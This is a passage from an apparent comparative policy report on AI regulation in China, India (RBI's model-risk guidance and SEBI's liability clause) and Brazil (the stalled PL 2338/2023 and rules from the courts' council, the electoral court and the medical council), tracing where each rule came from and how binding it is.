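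The government's wording became slightly firmer in May 2026, when the State Council's new plan called for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation. The legislature's own plan, published the same day, was more cautious. It called for the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting but set no date for deliberation. On 3 November an official of the national planning commission again promised to speed up a basic, comprehensive law. Caixin's report on his remarks, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted that China still had no national statute dedicated to AI. Three days later the legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed several laws, none of them on AI, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) shows.

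Zhi defended the slow pace in Legal Daily, arguing that AI is used so differently from one industry to another that separate rules can be more precise, while a law that tried to cover everything might contain little more than principles. He wants lawmakers to understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules before they write one. The government's priorities may be another reason for the slow pace. The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), a later policy paper in the same form as the 2017 plan, sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials trying to meet those targets have little reason to hurry a law that might slow companies down.

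Waiting has drawbacks too, because departmental rules can carry only small fines and other ministries need not follow the CAC's approach. Zhi himself proposes moving algorithm filing and security assessment into higher-level law in the next three to five years.

The missing statute also makes it hard to judge whether China met its 2025 goal. China has binding rules on recommendations, synthetic media, chatbots and labels, which amount to an initial system of AI law in the everyday sense. But in Chinese legal terminology, "laws and regulations" normally means statutes and State Council regulations, and the CAC's rules are neither. On that stricter reading, the main AI-specific achievement was the new article in the Cybersecurity Law.

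### Did the plan produce the rules?

The rules can be read as stages of a central design. DigiChina's translators introduced the 2017 plan as a "top-level design blueprint", and the order of events broadly fits its timetable, with ethical principles in 2019, binding rules from 2022 and a wider system by 2025. Zhi likewise describes a deliberate path, under the Party's central leadership, from separate rules to a single law. But he also explains that lawmakers dealt with the most urgent problems first, and no one writing a plan in 2017 could have predicted which those would be.

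Sheehan, however, writes in his 2024 paper that China's AI rules have "not been created by top-down edicts" from the Party leadership. He worked backwards from the final texts to find where each requirement originated. He traces the rule on recommendation algorithms to December 2016, when the founder of ByteDance told a magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, replied within days that algorithms made such editors even more necessary. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for which news a publication featured, but Toutiao had given that decision to software. The exchange took place seven months before the AI plan, and the rule that eventually followed does not contain the term "artificial intelligence".

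Other requirements came from unplanned events. A face-swapped television clip went viral in February 2019 and drew regulators' attention to deepfakes. In September 2020 a magazine described couriers running red lights to meet the times that delivery algorithms set. Advisers who worked on the recommendation rule told Sheehan that the resulting outcry led to the rule's protections for workers. Companies also had influence. The term "deep synthesis" comes from a 2020 report by the research institute of Tencent, a technology company with commercial reasons to prefer it to "deepfake".

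The citations also support Sheehan's reading. An official article accompanying the synthetic media rule gives as its reason a Party document of December 2020, rather than the 2017 plan. That document was the Party's first to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan credits the CAC with getting its own concerns into it, so even this was not simply an order from above. The science ministry, which was responsible for carrying out the 2017 plan, signed neither of the first two rules. It signed the generative AI rule in 2023 with the CAC and five other bodies, but the immediate reason for that rule was ChatGPT.

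The case that the plan led to the ethical principles and norms is much stronger, because they came from a committee connected to the ministry in charge of the plan. The plan may also have made regulation easier to defend within the government, since a regulator accused of holding back a favoured industry could answer that the State Council wanted laws by 2025. There would be little public evidence of that kind of influence. But the CAC already had the powers, a target in Toutiao and the Party's backing, so it would very probably have regulated recommendation algorithms without the plan.

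## India: a central bank's guidance and a securities regulator's rule

India's national AI strategy appeared a year after China's plan, but it set no dates for legislation and came from a body that cannot give orders to regulators. Two financial regulators have since dealt with AI in very different ways. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which oversees brokers, funds and exchanges, added a short liability clause to its binding regulations in February 2025. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and supervisor of lenders, issued much more detailed guidance on 3 December 2026, but a bank does not break the law just by not following it.

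### What the national papers asked of regulators

NITI Aayog, the central government's think tank, published the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in June 2018. It chose five priority fields: health care, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. Finance was not among them. NITI Aayog focused mostly on privacy when it discussed regulation. It suggested that some sectors might need their own frameworks in addition to a general data protection law, but gave no regulator a task or a deadline.

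In February 2021 NITI Aayog added seven principles for responsible AI, including equality, transparency and accountability, which it based on the Indian constitution. A second paper that August covered how to put them into practice and recommended stricter regulation where AI could do more harm. A bank supervisor could have started from these papers, but would have had to decide for itself which uses of AI in lending were harmful and what to require of them.

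The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the electronics ministry published in November 2025, were more specific about who should do what. The ministry saw no need for a general AI law at that stage because existing laws covered many of the risks. Sector regulators such as RBI and SEBI would remain responsible for enforcement in their own fields, and a new AI Governance Group would coordinate them. This is close to the British arrangement and has the same weakness, since no regulator has a legal duty to apply the guidelines.

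The 2025 guidelines also contain seven principles, but the ministry adapted them from a report that an RBI committee had published three months earlier, not from NITI Aayog's principles. By then RBI had been working on rules for lenders' models for more than a year.

### The draft of 2024

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) began with credit. Its draft circular, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit* (August 2024), applied model risk management to the models that lenders use to select borrowers, price loans and estimate losses. Every lender would need a board-approved policy, an inventory of its models and a validation process independent of the models' developers. Lenders would have to validate each model before use and at least once a year afterwards.

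The draft was strict in form, mostly using "shall" and citing the sections of three statutes that gave RBI the power to issue it. New models would have had to comply within three months, and lenders would have had six months to validate existing ones. RBI could also have sent its own experts to validate a lender's model, including one owned by a vendor.

The draft's definition covers any quantitative method that turns data into an output for credit decisions. Although the draft does not mention AI by name, it would have applied to a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not to a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

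RBI never finalised this circular. In December 2024 it appointed a committee to study AI across the whole of finance.

### The FREE-AI committee

The committee's name stands for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired it, and its members came from universities, banks, technology companies, a law firm and the electronics ministry. Its report of 13 August 2025 contains seven principles, which it calls "sutras", and 26 recommendations.

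The principles are broad. They include treating trust as the foundation, putting people first and preferring innovation to restraint. The recommendations are easier for an examiner to check. The committee recommended that lenders have a board-approved AI policy, keep an inventory of their AI systems, test them for weaknesses and tell customers when they are dealing with AI. It also wanted regulators to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, and suggested leniency for a firm's first AI error if the firm had taken proper precautions.

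The RBI surveyed 612 of the institutions it supervises for the report. Only 127, or 20.8 percent, used AI or were developing it, and most of those preferred fairly simple models. None of the smallest urban co-operative banks in the survey used AI. The figure counts all institutions equally, whatever their size, so the share of customers whose bank uses AI must be far higher. In a second, smaller survey, only about a third of respondents had any framework for their boards to oversee AI.

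Most lenders had little AI to regulate, which was a reason to wait. But those that had started using AI had done so before their boards were ready to oversee it, and a supervisor could deal with that more easily before the other four fifths adopted AI too.

### Boards, tiers and a spreadsheet

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) released its second draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), on 24 June 2026. It covers every kind of model and 11 types of institution, from the largest banks to rural co-operatives and credit bureaus. The definition of a model is so wide that, in RBI's example, a loan-pricing spreadsheet counts as one and belongs in the inventory if staff use it to set the rate a borrower pays. DSCI, an industry body for data protection, nevertheless considered the provisions on AI the most critical in its *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory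 Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026).

The board approves the overall framework and decides how much model risk the lender will accept. Management then sorts the models into risk tiers based on how important each model is to the business and to customers, how hard it is to understand, and, for AI, how much autonomy the lender gives it. The board's risk management committee must approve any high-risk model before use, but the lender may delegate approval of the others. RBI expects lenders to review the tiers at least once a year.

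Under one clause of the draft, low complexity should not pull down the rating of a highly important model. Suppose a lender scores its models from 1 to 5 on importance and on complexity and averages the two scores. A simple formula that decides every home loan gets 5 for importance and 1 for complexity, so its average of 3 puts it in the middle tier. Under the clause, the formula should probably be rated high-risk instead, and the committee would see it.

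Lenders also have to keep retired models in the inventory for at least ten years. If a borrower complains in 2032 about a loan refused in 2027, the lender should still be able to establish which model produced the refusal and who approved that model.

### Vendors' models

The section on third-party models will probably cause lenders the most work. A lender remains accountable for a model it buys and should arrange its own independent validation, even if the vendor supplies certificates. The contract should give the lender enough technical documentation for that validation, and should give both the lender and its supervisor audit rights. The risk committee should watch bought models more closely than others, even when the bought models are in the lowest tier.

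A small co-operative bank that buys a credit-scoring model could, for instance, test it without access to the vendor's code by running it on 5,000 of the bank's own past loans and comparing the predictions with what the borrowers repaid. If the vendor will not disclose which data the model uses, the bank should identify and limit the resulting risks, for example by using the model only for small loans and having an officer check the refusals.

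This is much more practical than telling the bank that it is accountable, but it is expensive. If 200 co-operative banks buy the same model, each should validate it separately. Some of this repetition is useful, because a model that works for shopkeepers in Mumbai may fail for farmers in Bihar. But much of it is unnecessary, and the June draft has no arrangement for banks to share the common work. A bank without a statistician will have to hire a consultant or do without the model.

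Large general-purpose models present a harder problem. The draft warns that a provider's updates can change how these "frontier AI models" behave. A bank that validated its customer-service assistant in March could find it behaving differently in April without having changed anything itself. The bank can repeat its tests and keep a fallback, but it cannot stop the provider from changing the model unless the contract allows it to.

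### Human override

Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reported that under the draft no AI model should operate without a way to shut it down immediately. Under the clause, which is a little looser, lenders should establish human oversight of AI models through "appropriate" measures, which include ways to override, suspend or deactivate them, "including kill-switch arrangements".

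An off switch is of limited use without something to replace the model. If a bank turns off its fraud detection with no fallback, it must either let suspicious payments through or stop good ones until staff can check them. Under the draft's chapter on business continuity, lenders should plan fallbacks such as manual work or a substitute model. An examiner could usefully read the two clauses together and ask the bank to rehearse both the shutdown and the fallback.

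RBI also anticipated that human oversight can become a formality. Lenders should take account of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer, and of decision fatigue. A credit officer who confirms 300 of a model's refusals a day is unlikely to challenge many of them. The staff in charge of oversight should understand the model well enough to overrule it, and the lender should review their interventions periodically. If an officer has not overruled the model in six months, the model may be excellent, or the officer may not be checking its decisions.

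Under RBI's guidance, lenders should tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system and let them ask for a person. A general clause on consumers says that a lender should not use any model that "harms consumer" and that its complaints procedure should cover grievances about models. Read literally, the first part would rule out almost every credit model, since all of them wrongly refuse someone. Lenders should also assess models that might treat some groups of customers unfairly and correct them, but RBI lets lenders choose how to measure fairness, as the Singaporean and British regulators do.

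### What changed between the drafts and the final text

RBI took comments for a month and issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) describes requirements that follow the June draft closely. RBI had made the larger changes between 2024 and June 2026.

| Subject | Draft circular, August 2024 | Draft guidance, June 2026 | Final guidance, December 2026 |
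|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Instructions under named statutory powers | Guidance, with no such power cited | Guidance |
| Models covered | Credit models | All models that affect decisions | All models, including AI |
| Approval | A board committee approves every credit model | The board's risk committee approves high-risk models | The board's risk committee approves high-risk models |
| Periodic review | Validation of every model at least once a year | Review of risk tiers at least once a year; validation on the lender's own schedule | Review of risk tiers at least once a year |
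| Vendors' models | Lender accountable; same validation as for its own models | Own validation even if the vendor supplies a certificate | Own validation even if the vendor supplies a certificate |
| Human control | Lenders document any override | Override, suspension or deactivation, including a kill switch | Intervention, override, suspension or deactivation |

The June and December versions cover the same institutions and use the same main factors in their risk tiers. To "intervene" is a milder form of human control than any override mechanism listed in June, although the June draft's provision for a human "in the loop" already amounted to much the same. Nothing that EconoTimes reports suggests that lenders won a major concession in the consultation.

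Lenders had gained more before it began. Under the 2024 draft, a lender's committee would have had to approve even minor credit models, and every model would have needed validation each year. The later texts let a lender concentrate on the models that matter, which is sensible for an institution whose inventory includes hundreds of spreadsheets. The change of legal form is harder to justify on those grounds.

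### Is the guidance binding?

RBI's strongest general instrument is the binding direction, which it can issue to banks under Section 35A of the Banking Regulation Act. Other statutes give it similar powers over non-bank lenders. If a bank breaks a direction, RBI can fine it up to 10 million rupees (about $100,000) or twice the amount involved, whichever is larger. A guidance note explains how a well-run institution manages a risk, and departing from it does not by itself lead to a fine.

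The June 2026 draft belongs with the guidance notes. It states its expectations of lenders with "should" and, unlike the 2024 draft, cites no statutory power to issue binding instructions. If the guidance conflicts with a direction, the direction prevails. The Reserve Bank of India's press release *RBI issues draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management’* (2026) describes the contents as broad regulatory expectations. RBI still uses this form deliberately. On 28 November 2025, the day it consolidated thousands of old circulars into 244 sets of directions, it published its *Guidance Note on Market Risk Management* (2025) as a separate document.

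The new guidance replaces the chapter on credit risk models in a guidance note of October 2002. Its wording and the missing statutory powers are better evidence of its status than this replacement, because the strict draft of 2024 would have repealed the same chapter.

The guidance is therefore a supervisory expectation on the outcome scale, like Singapore's parallel guidelines. Firms may not notice much difference between this and a rule. *RBI’s Draft Model Risk Management Guidelines, 2026* (2026), an advisory note from the consultancy Vinod Kothari, told non-bank lenders that a board-approved framework was "mandatory", although the draft says only that they should have one. This misstates the law but is reasonable advice for a company that RBI licenses and inspects.

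RBI can also issue a binding order to a single bank when its examiners find a weakness. In April 2024 it used section 35A to stop Kotak Mahindra Bank, one of India's largest private banks, from taking on new customers online and issuing new credit cards. Examiners had found serious deficiencies in the bank's IT two years in a row, and the bank had not adequately fixed them. The restrictions lasted almost ten months. The case did not involve AI, and RBI could rely on existing IT requirements, but a bank that ignored repeated findings about an unvalidated lending model would take a similar risk.

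Smaller institutions face less of this pressure. RBI is unlikely to examine a rural co-operative's models as often as a national bank's, and without a penalty the co-operative may reasonably spend its money elsewhere. RBI may have chosen guidance because a binding text covering every model would have put many small institutions in breach from the first day. It could have avoided that problem by making a few basic duties binding for large banks only. These could easily have included the inventory and the board's approval, since RBI had been ready to require both by law in 2024.

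The change also fits RBI's wish to see lenders use more AI. In August 2026, between the draft and the final text, its governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told bankers that AI was "a capability to be responsibly harnessed", as TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* reported. He argued that it could approve borrowers whom human officers would have rejected. He has a point, because many Indians have no credit history, and a model that uses other data may find good borrowers among them. But the same data can also be a proxy for caste, religion or region, so the fairness assessment matters more for lenders that follow his advice.

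RBI has been firmer on related subjects. ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026) describes a July draft that would require institutions to set up a board-level data governance committee. Kawale's *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in November RBI issued a consolidated cybersecurity rulebook for non-bank payment companies, partly in response to vulnerabilities that AI creates. Its requirements include annual system audits. For AI models themselves, RBI has said only that further requirements may follow, without giving a timetable.

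### SEBI makes firms answer for their tools

SEBI's process was much shorter. In November 2024 it proposed making the firms and exchanges it regulates responsible for any AI they use, and its board approved the proposal a month later. In February 2025 SEBI amended its regulations on intermediaries, such as brokers and portfolio managers, to add this responsibility. It had already placed a similar duty on investment advisers and research analysts in December 2024.

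The clause makes a firm that uses AI or machine learning solely responsible for the privacy, security and integrity of investors' data, for the output it relies on, and for complying with the law. This holds whether the firm built the tool or bought it, and regardless of the scale of use. A two-person advisory firm that drafts recommendations with a commercial chatbot is as responsible for them as a large broker is for its own trading model.

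Because the duty is in a regulation, SEBI can penalise a breach. When it adopted the amendment, the SEBI Act set a general penalty of 100,000 to 10 million rupees for breaches with no specific penalty. SEBI could also suspend or cancel a firm's registration, which would hurt most brokers far more.

Suppose a broker's chatbot tells a client that she cannot lose more than she invests in a risky derivative, and she loses three times as much. Under the clause, the broker cannot defend itself against SEBI by arguing that its vendor guaranteed the chatbot's accuracy, though it can still sue the vendor. If a bank's chatbot made a comparable mistake about a loan, RBI could also treat the bank as accountable, but it could impose a fine only under an older binding rule, such as one on disclosing charges.

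The SEBI clause is weaker on prevention. It does not require the broker to test the chatbot, list it in an inventory or give anyone the power to switch it off, and it does not define a bad output. SEBI would usually combine the clause with another duty, such as the ban on misleading clients, so its main effect is to stop the broker from blaming the chatbot or its supplier. Singapore's 2018 principle on models from outside suppliers made the same point but was not legally binding.

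SEBI seems to have recognised the gap, because in June 2025 it consulted on guidelines for responsible use that covered testing, governance, fairness and disclosure to investors. It settled liability first and then turned to precautions, whereas RBI detailed the precautions and left liability to its existing rules. RBI's text is more helpful to a bank's risk manager, but SEBI's is more useful to an investor who has lost money, because the firm cannot pass the blame to its supplier. Any penalty still goes to the state, and the investor must seek compensation separately.

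The securities regulator's binding clause was probably easier to adopt because firms can comply with it on the first day without buying anything or hiring anyone. RBI's requirements cost money from the start, and making them legally binding would have made noncompliance more serious for thousands of institutions at once.

### Did the strategy lead to the rules?

The committee's report came a year after RBI's first draft, so it cannot have prompted the draft, which already contained the board's policy, the inventory, independent validation, the lender's responsibility for vendors' models and a bias check. These are standard parts of model risk management, and RBI would very likely have introduced them without any AI committee.

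The committee may have influenced the 2026 draft's long chapter on AI, which the earlier draft lacked. The chapter includes tests in which staff try to make a model misbehave, safeguards against invented answers, disclosure to customers and human oversight. Several of these resemble the committee's recommendations. The Reserve Bank of India's *RBI invites public comments on the draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles’* (2026) lists the committee's report as a step between the drafts, but also mentions lenders' growing use of models, including AI, across their business. Generative AI had spread between the drafts and foreign supervisors were publishing similar texts, so RBI might have written much of the chapter without the committee.

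The June draft also leaves out some of the committee's proposals. It provides for internal reports on breaches and incidents, but not for reporting AI incidents to RBI. It does not require lenders to tell the public how they govern AI.

There is little sign that the national papers shaped any of this. The only strategy the June draft cites is Utkarsh 2029, RBI's own plan. NITI Aayog's principles may have made the vocabulary of fairness and accountability familiar, but RBI published its first draft more than three years after them, and that draft covered credit models without mentioning AI. The 2025 guidelines appeared well before the second draft and could have encouraged RBI to continue, but they mostly confirmed a responsibility it already had.

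Influence in the other direction, from RBI to the national policy, is easier to document. The electronics ministry took its seven principles from RBI's committee and adapted them to fit all sectors. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras sat on that committee and then chaired the group that drafted the national guidelines. Because RBI's principles came first, their similarity to the national ones is not evidence that RBI put the national policy into practice.

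SEBI's amendment is even harder to credit to national policy. SEBI proposed it before RBI's committee existed and a year before the national guidelines. It had been following AI since January 2019, when it told brokers to report the AI systems they used so that it could build an inventory. NITI Aayog's strategy, published seven months earlier, may have drawn attention to AI, but SEBI was acting under its own statute to learn about tools that brokers were already selling to investors.

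## Brazil: sector bodies that made rules while the general AI bill waited

Brazil's Congress has been working on a general AI law for several years, whereas India's government decided that it did not need one for the time being. Brazil's current bill, from 2023, has been waiting in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since March 2025. In the meantime, three bodies used their existing legal powers to make AI rules for their own fields: the electoral court, the council that oversees the courts and the council that regulates doctors. They had little help from the national AI strategy, and the first of them acted before the strategy existed.

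### A strategy without deadlines

The science ministry published the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA, from its Portuguese initials) in April 2021. It draws on the OECD's AI principles, which Brazil had endorsed in 2019, and lists more than 70 actions under nine headings, including education, public security, and legislation and ethical use. The strategy counts as a statement on the outcome scale.

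Critics objected that most of the actions had no target, budget or responsible body. Ronaldo Lemos, a lawyer who helped to write Brazil's internet law, was among the harshest. The criticism was fair, because nobody can judge an action such as encouraging ethical AI a failure if no one has to do a stated amount of it by a certain date. The American order of 2019 at least had a deadline, so researchers could count the agencies that missed it.

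The next government addressed the funding problem in July 2024, when it presented a Brazilian AI Plan for 2024 to 2028 worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion), with specific projects such as a supercomputer. But only about 100 million reais, less than half a percent, was for regulation and governance. The plan is mainly an investment programme and leaves the rules to Congress.

### The bill in Congress

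Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced bill PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), the bill received almost 200 amendments before the parties reached an agreement, and the full Senate passed it on 10 December 2024. As part of the agreement, senators removed social media algorithms from the list of high-risk systems.

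The bill sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people and their fundamental rights. It would ban a few uses and require impact assessments for high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. People affected by those systems could ask for an explanation and a human review. Penalties could reach 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2 percent of revenue per violation. Sector regulators would keep authority over their own fields, and the data protection authority would coordinate them.

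The bill reached the Chamber on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). In April, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered the creation of a 34-member special committee (Congresso em Foco, *Hugo determina criação de comissão especial para regulamentação da IA*, 2025). The committee scheduled hearings until September, followed by a report and a vote (Câmara dos Deputados, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). The hearings ended on schedule on 30 September, after 12 sessions (summarised in Data Privacy Brasil, 2025), but the report did not follow.

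By June 2026 a vote seemed close. *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the main subjects of the coming week in Congress. Two days later Motta ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports his three reasons: Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the member responsible for the report, had not finished it; urgent bills, which take priority over everything else, were blocking the agenda; and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. If deputies amend the bill, it returns to the Senate, which can reject the changes, so deputies have little reason to fight over a text before they know what the Senate will accept.

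In July the Chamber postponed the vote until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. By 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Ribeiro has to take a position on each.

These procedural reasons are real, but they do not explain why a committee that had finished its hearings could not agree on a report in over a year. Copyright is part of the reason. The bill would require AI developers to pay rights holders (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). Publishers and artists care a great deal about this payment, but it would raise the cost of training a model in Brazil. At a debate in August, experts and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism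 and copyright without holding back innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). The Chamber has not managed to draft that compromise.

In *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, the columnist Matheus Leitão (2026) blames lobbying for the delay, describing a group of deputies aligned with the large platforms that has held up both the AI bill and a competition bill. He writes that the companies want to postpone the vote for as long as possible and then strip the AI bill of substance, leaving risk classification and copyright to later regulation. Most of his details, such as letters to deputies' offices, concern the competition bill, so he offers less evidence about the AI bill. But his account fits the repeated postponements, and each delay benefits companies that expect to pay for training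 data.

The bill was still stalled on 23 November, when Leitão's column appeared. The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, the bill would carry over to the next one because it came from the Senate, but the special committee would end and the new deputies would need to set up another.

### Rules for courts

The three sector bodies did not need to wait for any of this.

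| Body | Main duties | Who must comply | Penalties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Council of Justice | Classify AI systems by risk; check every AI draft of a decision | Courts and judges, except the Supreme Federal Court | Order to stop using a system; discipline for judges | An inquiry in 2023, under the earlier resolution |
| Superior Electoral Court | Label AI content in campaigns; use no deepfakes | Candidates, parties, campaigners and platforms | Removal of content, fines, loss of candidacy or office | Removals and fines in the 2024 campaigns |
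| Federal Council of Medicine | Keep clinical decisions with the doctor; inform the patient | Doctors, and hospitals mostly through their doctors | From a confidential warning to loss of licence | In force only since August 2026 |

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) supervises the courts' administration and judges' conduct. *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2026) explains that the constitution allows the CNJ to issue regulations within that remit. The council's Resolution 332 of August 2020 required courts to test AI models for discrimination and to register them on a shared platform. Courts had to stop using any model whose discriminatory bias they could not remove. Singapore's 2018 fairness principle, by comparison, allowed firms to disadvantage one group if they could justify it.

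Resolution 332 covered software that sorted cases or suggested precedents, but it offered little guidance on chatbots that could write a whole judgment. The council replaced it with Resolution 615 of March 2025, which took effect that July. Leal and Trinks (2025) trace the change between the two resolutions in *Uso da Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário Brasileiro*.

The new resolution sorts AI systems by what they do. Its annex, CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), treats systems as high-risk if they help weigh evidence in contested cases. Systems that profile people are also high-risk unless they meet the criteria for a lower risk level. A court may use software to compare a witness's statement with the documents in a case, but it must first assess the software's impact and then monitor it. The resolution bans software that scores a witness's credibility from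 her personality or social situation. A tool that only transcribes the hearing is low-risk and faces far fewer requirements.

Under the text the council approved, a judge may let a generative tool draft a decision but has to check and revise the draft, and remains fully responsible for the result, Itabira Online reported at the time. The judge can choose whether to mention the tool in the decision, so the losing party might not find out that it was used. An auditor can find out, because the court's internal system has to record the use.

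The council can order a court to stop using a system and can discipline judges, with penalties that start at a warning, but it cannot fine a court. In the best-known case, which came under the earlier resolution, the council opened an inquiry in November 2023 into a federal judge in the state of Acre whose decision cited precedents invented by ChatGPT. The losing side's lawyer had searched for the precedents and found none. The judge attributed the mistake to an assistant, and the regional court's oversight office warned staff not to use tools without official approval.

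There is some disagreement about how binding Resolution 615 is. A database at Colombia's Universidad de los Andes classes it as guidelines, probably because its title uses that word. *Uso da inteligência artificial pelo Poder Judiciário e a legalidade da Resolução* (Spohr and Fontanela, 2025) examines whether the council infringed the principle of legality, which requires duties to have a basis in law, by regulating generative AI itself. The council has a strong precedent, because the Supreme Federal Court upheld its ban on nepotism in the courts even though no statute contained one. The AI resolution names who must comply, has a constitutional basis and exposes judges to discipline, so it belongs with the binding rules despite its title.

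However, it binds only the courts. The bar association's recommendation to lawyers, OAB (2024), carries no penalty of its own, but judges can punish lawyers under ordinary procedural law. In April 2023, a member of the electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais (about $500) for bad-faith litigation after he filed a text written with ChatGPT.

### Rules for election campaigns

The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) organises Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them. By law it can issue detailed instructions until 5 March of an election year, a deadline that Congress does not have. It held hearings on its draft rules in January 2024 and adopted Resolution 23.732 on 27 February, in time for the municipal elections that October.

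Campaigns may use AI-generated material if they label it clearly, for example with a watermark on an image or a notice at the start of a recording. They may not use deepfakes to help or harm a candidate. The court defines a deepfake as synthetic audio or video that creates or alters a person's likeness or voice. A candidate for mayor may therefore post a labeled AI picture of the park she plans to build, but she may not clone her own voice to greet 50,000 voters by name, even though she consented and nobody has lied about her. The court evidently preferred a ban that is easy to apply over one that would require a judge to decide, during a campaign, which deepfakes mislead people.

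Platforms are also liable if they do not promptly remove certain content, including prohibited deepfakes, during the election period. Prompt removal matters because a false video can do damage in the last three days of a campaign, long before a court rules on who made it.

Brazil's election law forbids the electoral court from creating new penalties, so the court attached its deepfake ban to existing offences. A candidate who breaks the ban can be guilty of abuse of power and misuse of the media, and can lose the candidacy or, after the election, the office. Fines for unlawful online campaigning are usually between 5,000 and 30,000 reais (about $900 to $5,500), so losing office is the more serious deterrent.

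Regional electoral courts ordered the removal of deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns and fined some of the people responsible, so this resolution ranks at the top of the outcome scale. Removing someone from office requires proof of much more serious conduct, but the Superior Electoral Court has done it over false information. In 2021 it removed a state deputy, Fernando Francischini, for spreading false claims about voting machines in a Facebook live broadcast. That case did not involve AI, but a lawyer would certainly mention it when advising a campaign that planned to use a cloned voice.

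In March 2026 the electoral court tightened the rules for that year's general elections. It banned new AI content showing candidates between 72 hours before the vote and 24 hours after it, and told AI providers not to let their systems recommend candidates, even when a user asks. Startupi described the demands on companies as immediate and severe. These rules cover chatbot developers, whom neither the courts' council nor the medical council can easily regulate. The general AI bill was supposed to cover those developers too, but it was on hold until after the elections.

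### Rules for doctors

The Federal Council of Medicine approved its resolution on AI on 11 February 2026. Its legal basis, according to the official text (CFM, 2026), is a 1957 law that put the council in charge of medical ethics. According to the Brazilian Medical Association's guide, *Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (AMB, 2026), the resolution applies to every doctor who uses, develops or contracts for AI, including in research, teaching and management. Doctors had 180 days to adapt, and systems already in use also had to comply.

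The central rule is that AI supports the doctor, who remains responsible for every clinical decision. Suppose software marks nothing on a chest scan, and a radiologist with 80 more scans to read signs the report without looking closely. If the patient has a tumour, the radiologist cannot defend herself before the council by blaming the software. Doctors must also tell patients about the use of AI. Radiologists have used such tools for longer than most specialists, and their professional college followed the drafting closely, according to CBR's *Normatização do Uso da Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (2026).

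The resolution also gives doctors an express right to use AI as a support tool, as Mayer Brown's *Brazilian CFM Issues Resolution on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2026) notes, and it requires medical institutions to follow standards on auditing, monitoring and training. The council's authority to impose these institutional requirements is weaker, and Machado Meyer's *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications* calls its authority over the development and oversight of AI systems "questionable". The 1957 law lets medical councils discipline doctors, and the councils can reach a hospital through its medical director, but they cannot discipline a software company that employs no doctors. The company's product may need approval from the health agency Anvisa, which has had specific rules for medical software since 2022, but that approval does not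 cover how doctors use the product.

A doctor who breaks the rules can receive a confidential warning, a public reprimand or a suspension of up to 30 days, or can lose the licence to practise. The resolution has applied only since late August 2026, and disciplinary proceedings are confidential, so a first case could already be under way without the public knowing.

Doctors in Rio Grande do Sul could have had AI rules earlier. Their regional council wrote a resolution in March 2025 and published it on 28 May. The federal council revoked it eight days later (CFM, 2025). One national standard is easier for doctors and hospitals to follow than 27 regional ones, but the federal council removed the only existing rule 14 months before its own came into force.

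### Where the rules came from

The council issued the first court resolution in August 2020, about eight months before EBIA, which is too early for it to be a product of the strategy. Its preamble cites the European charter on AI in judicial systems, which a Council of Europe body adopted in 2018. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court also began developing Victor, a system for sorting appeals by subject, that year. The council therefore already had a foreign model to borrow from and software in its own courts to regulate.

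Resolution 615 came well after EBIA, but its stated reasons relate to the courts. CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) begins by citing the earlier resolution and the rapid development of large language models. The version the council voted on, CNJ (2025), also refers to public hearings in September 2024 and to a working group on generative AI that the council created on 30 November 2023, the same month as the inquiry in Acre. The dates do not prove that one case led to the working group, but invented precedents in a real judgment are a more likely reason for the group than a two-year-old strategy.

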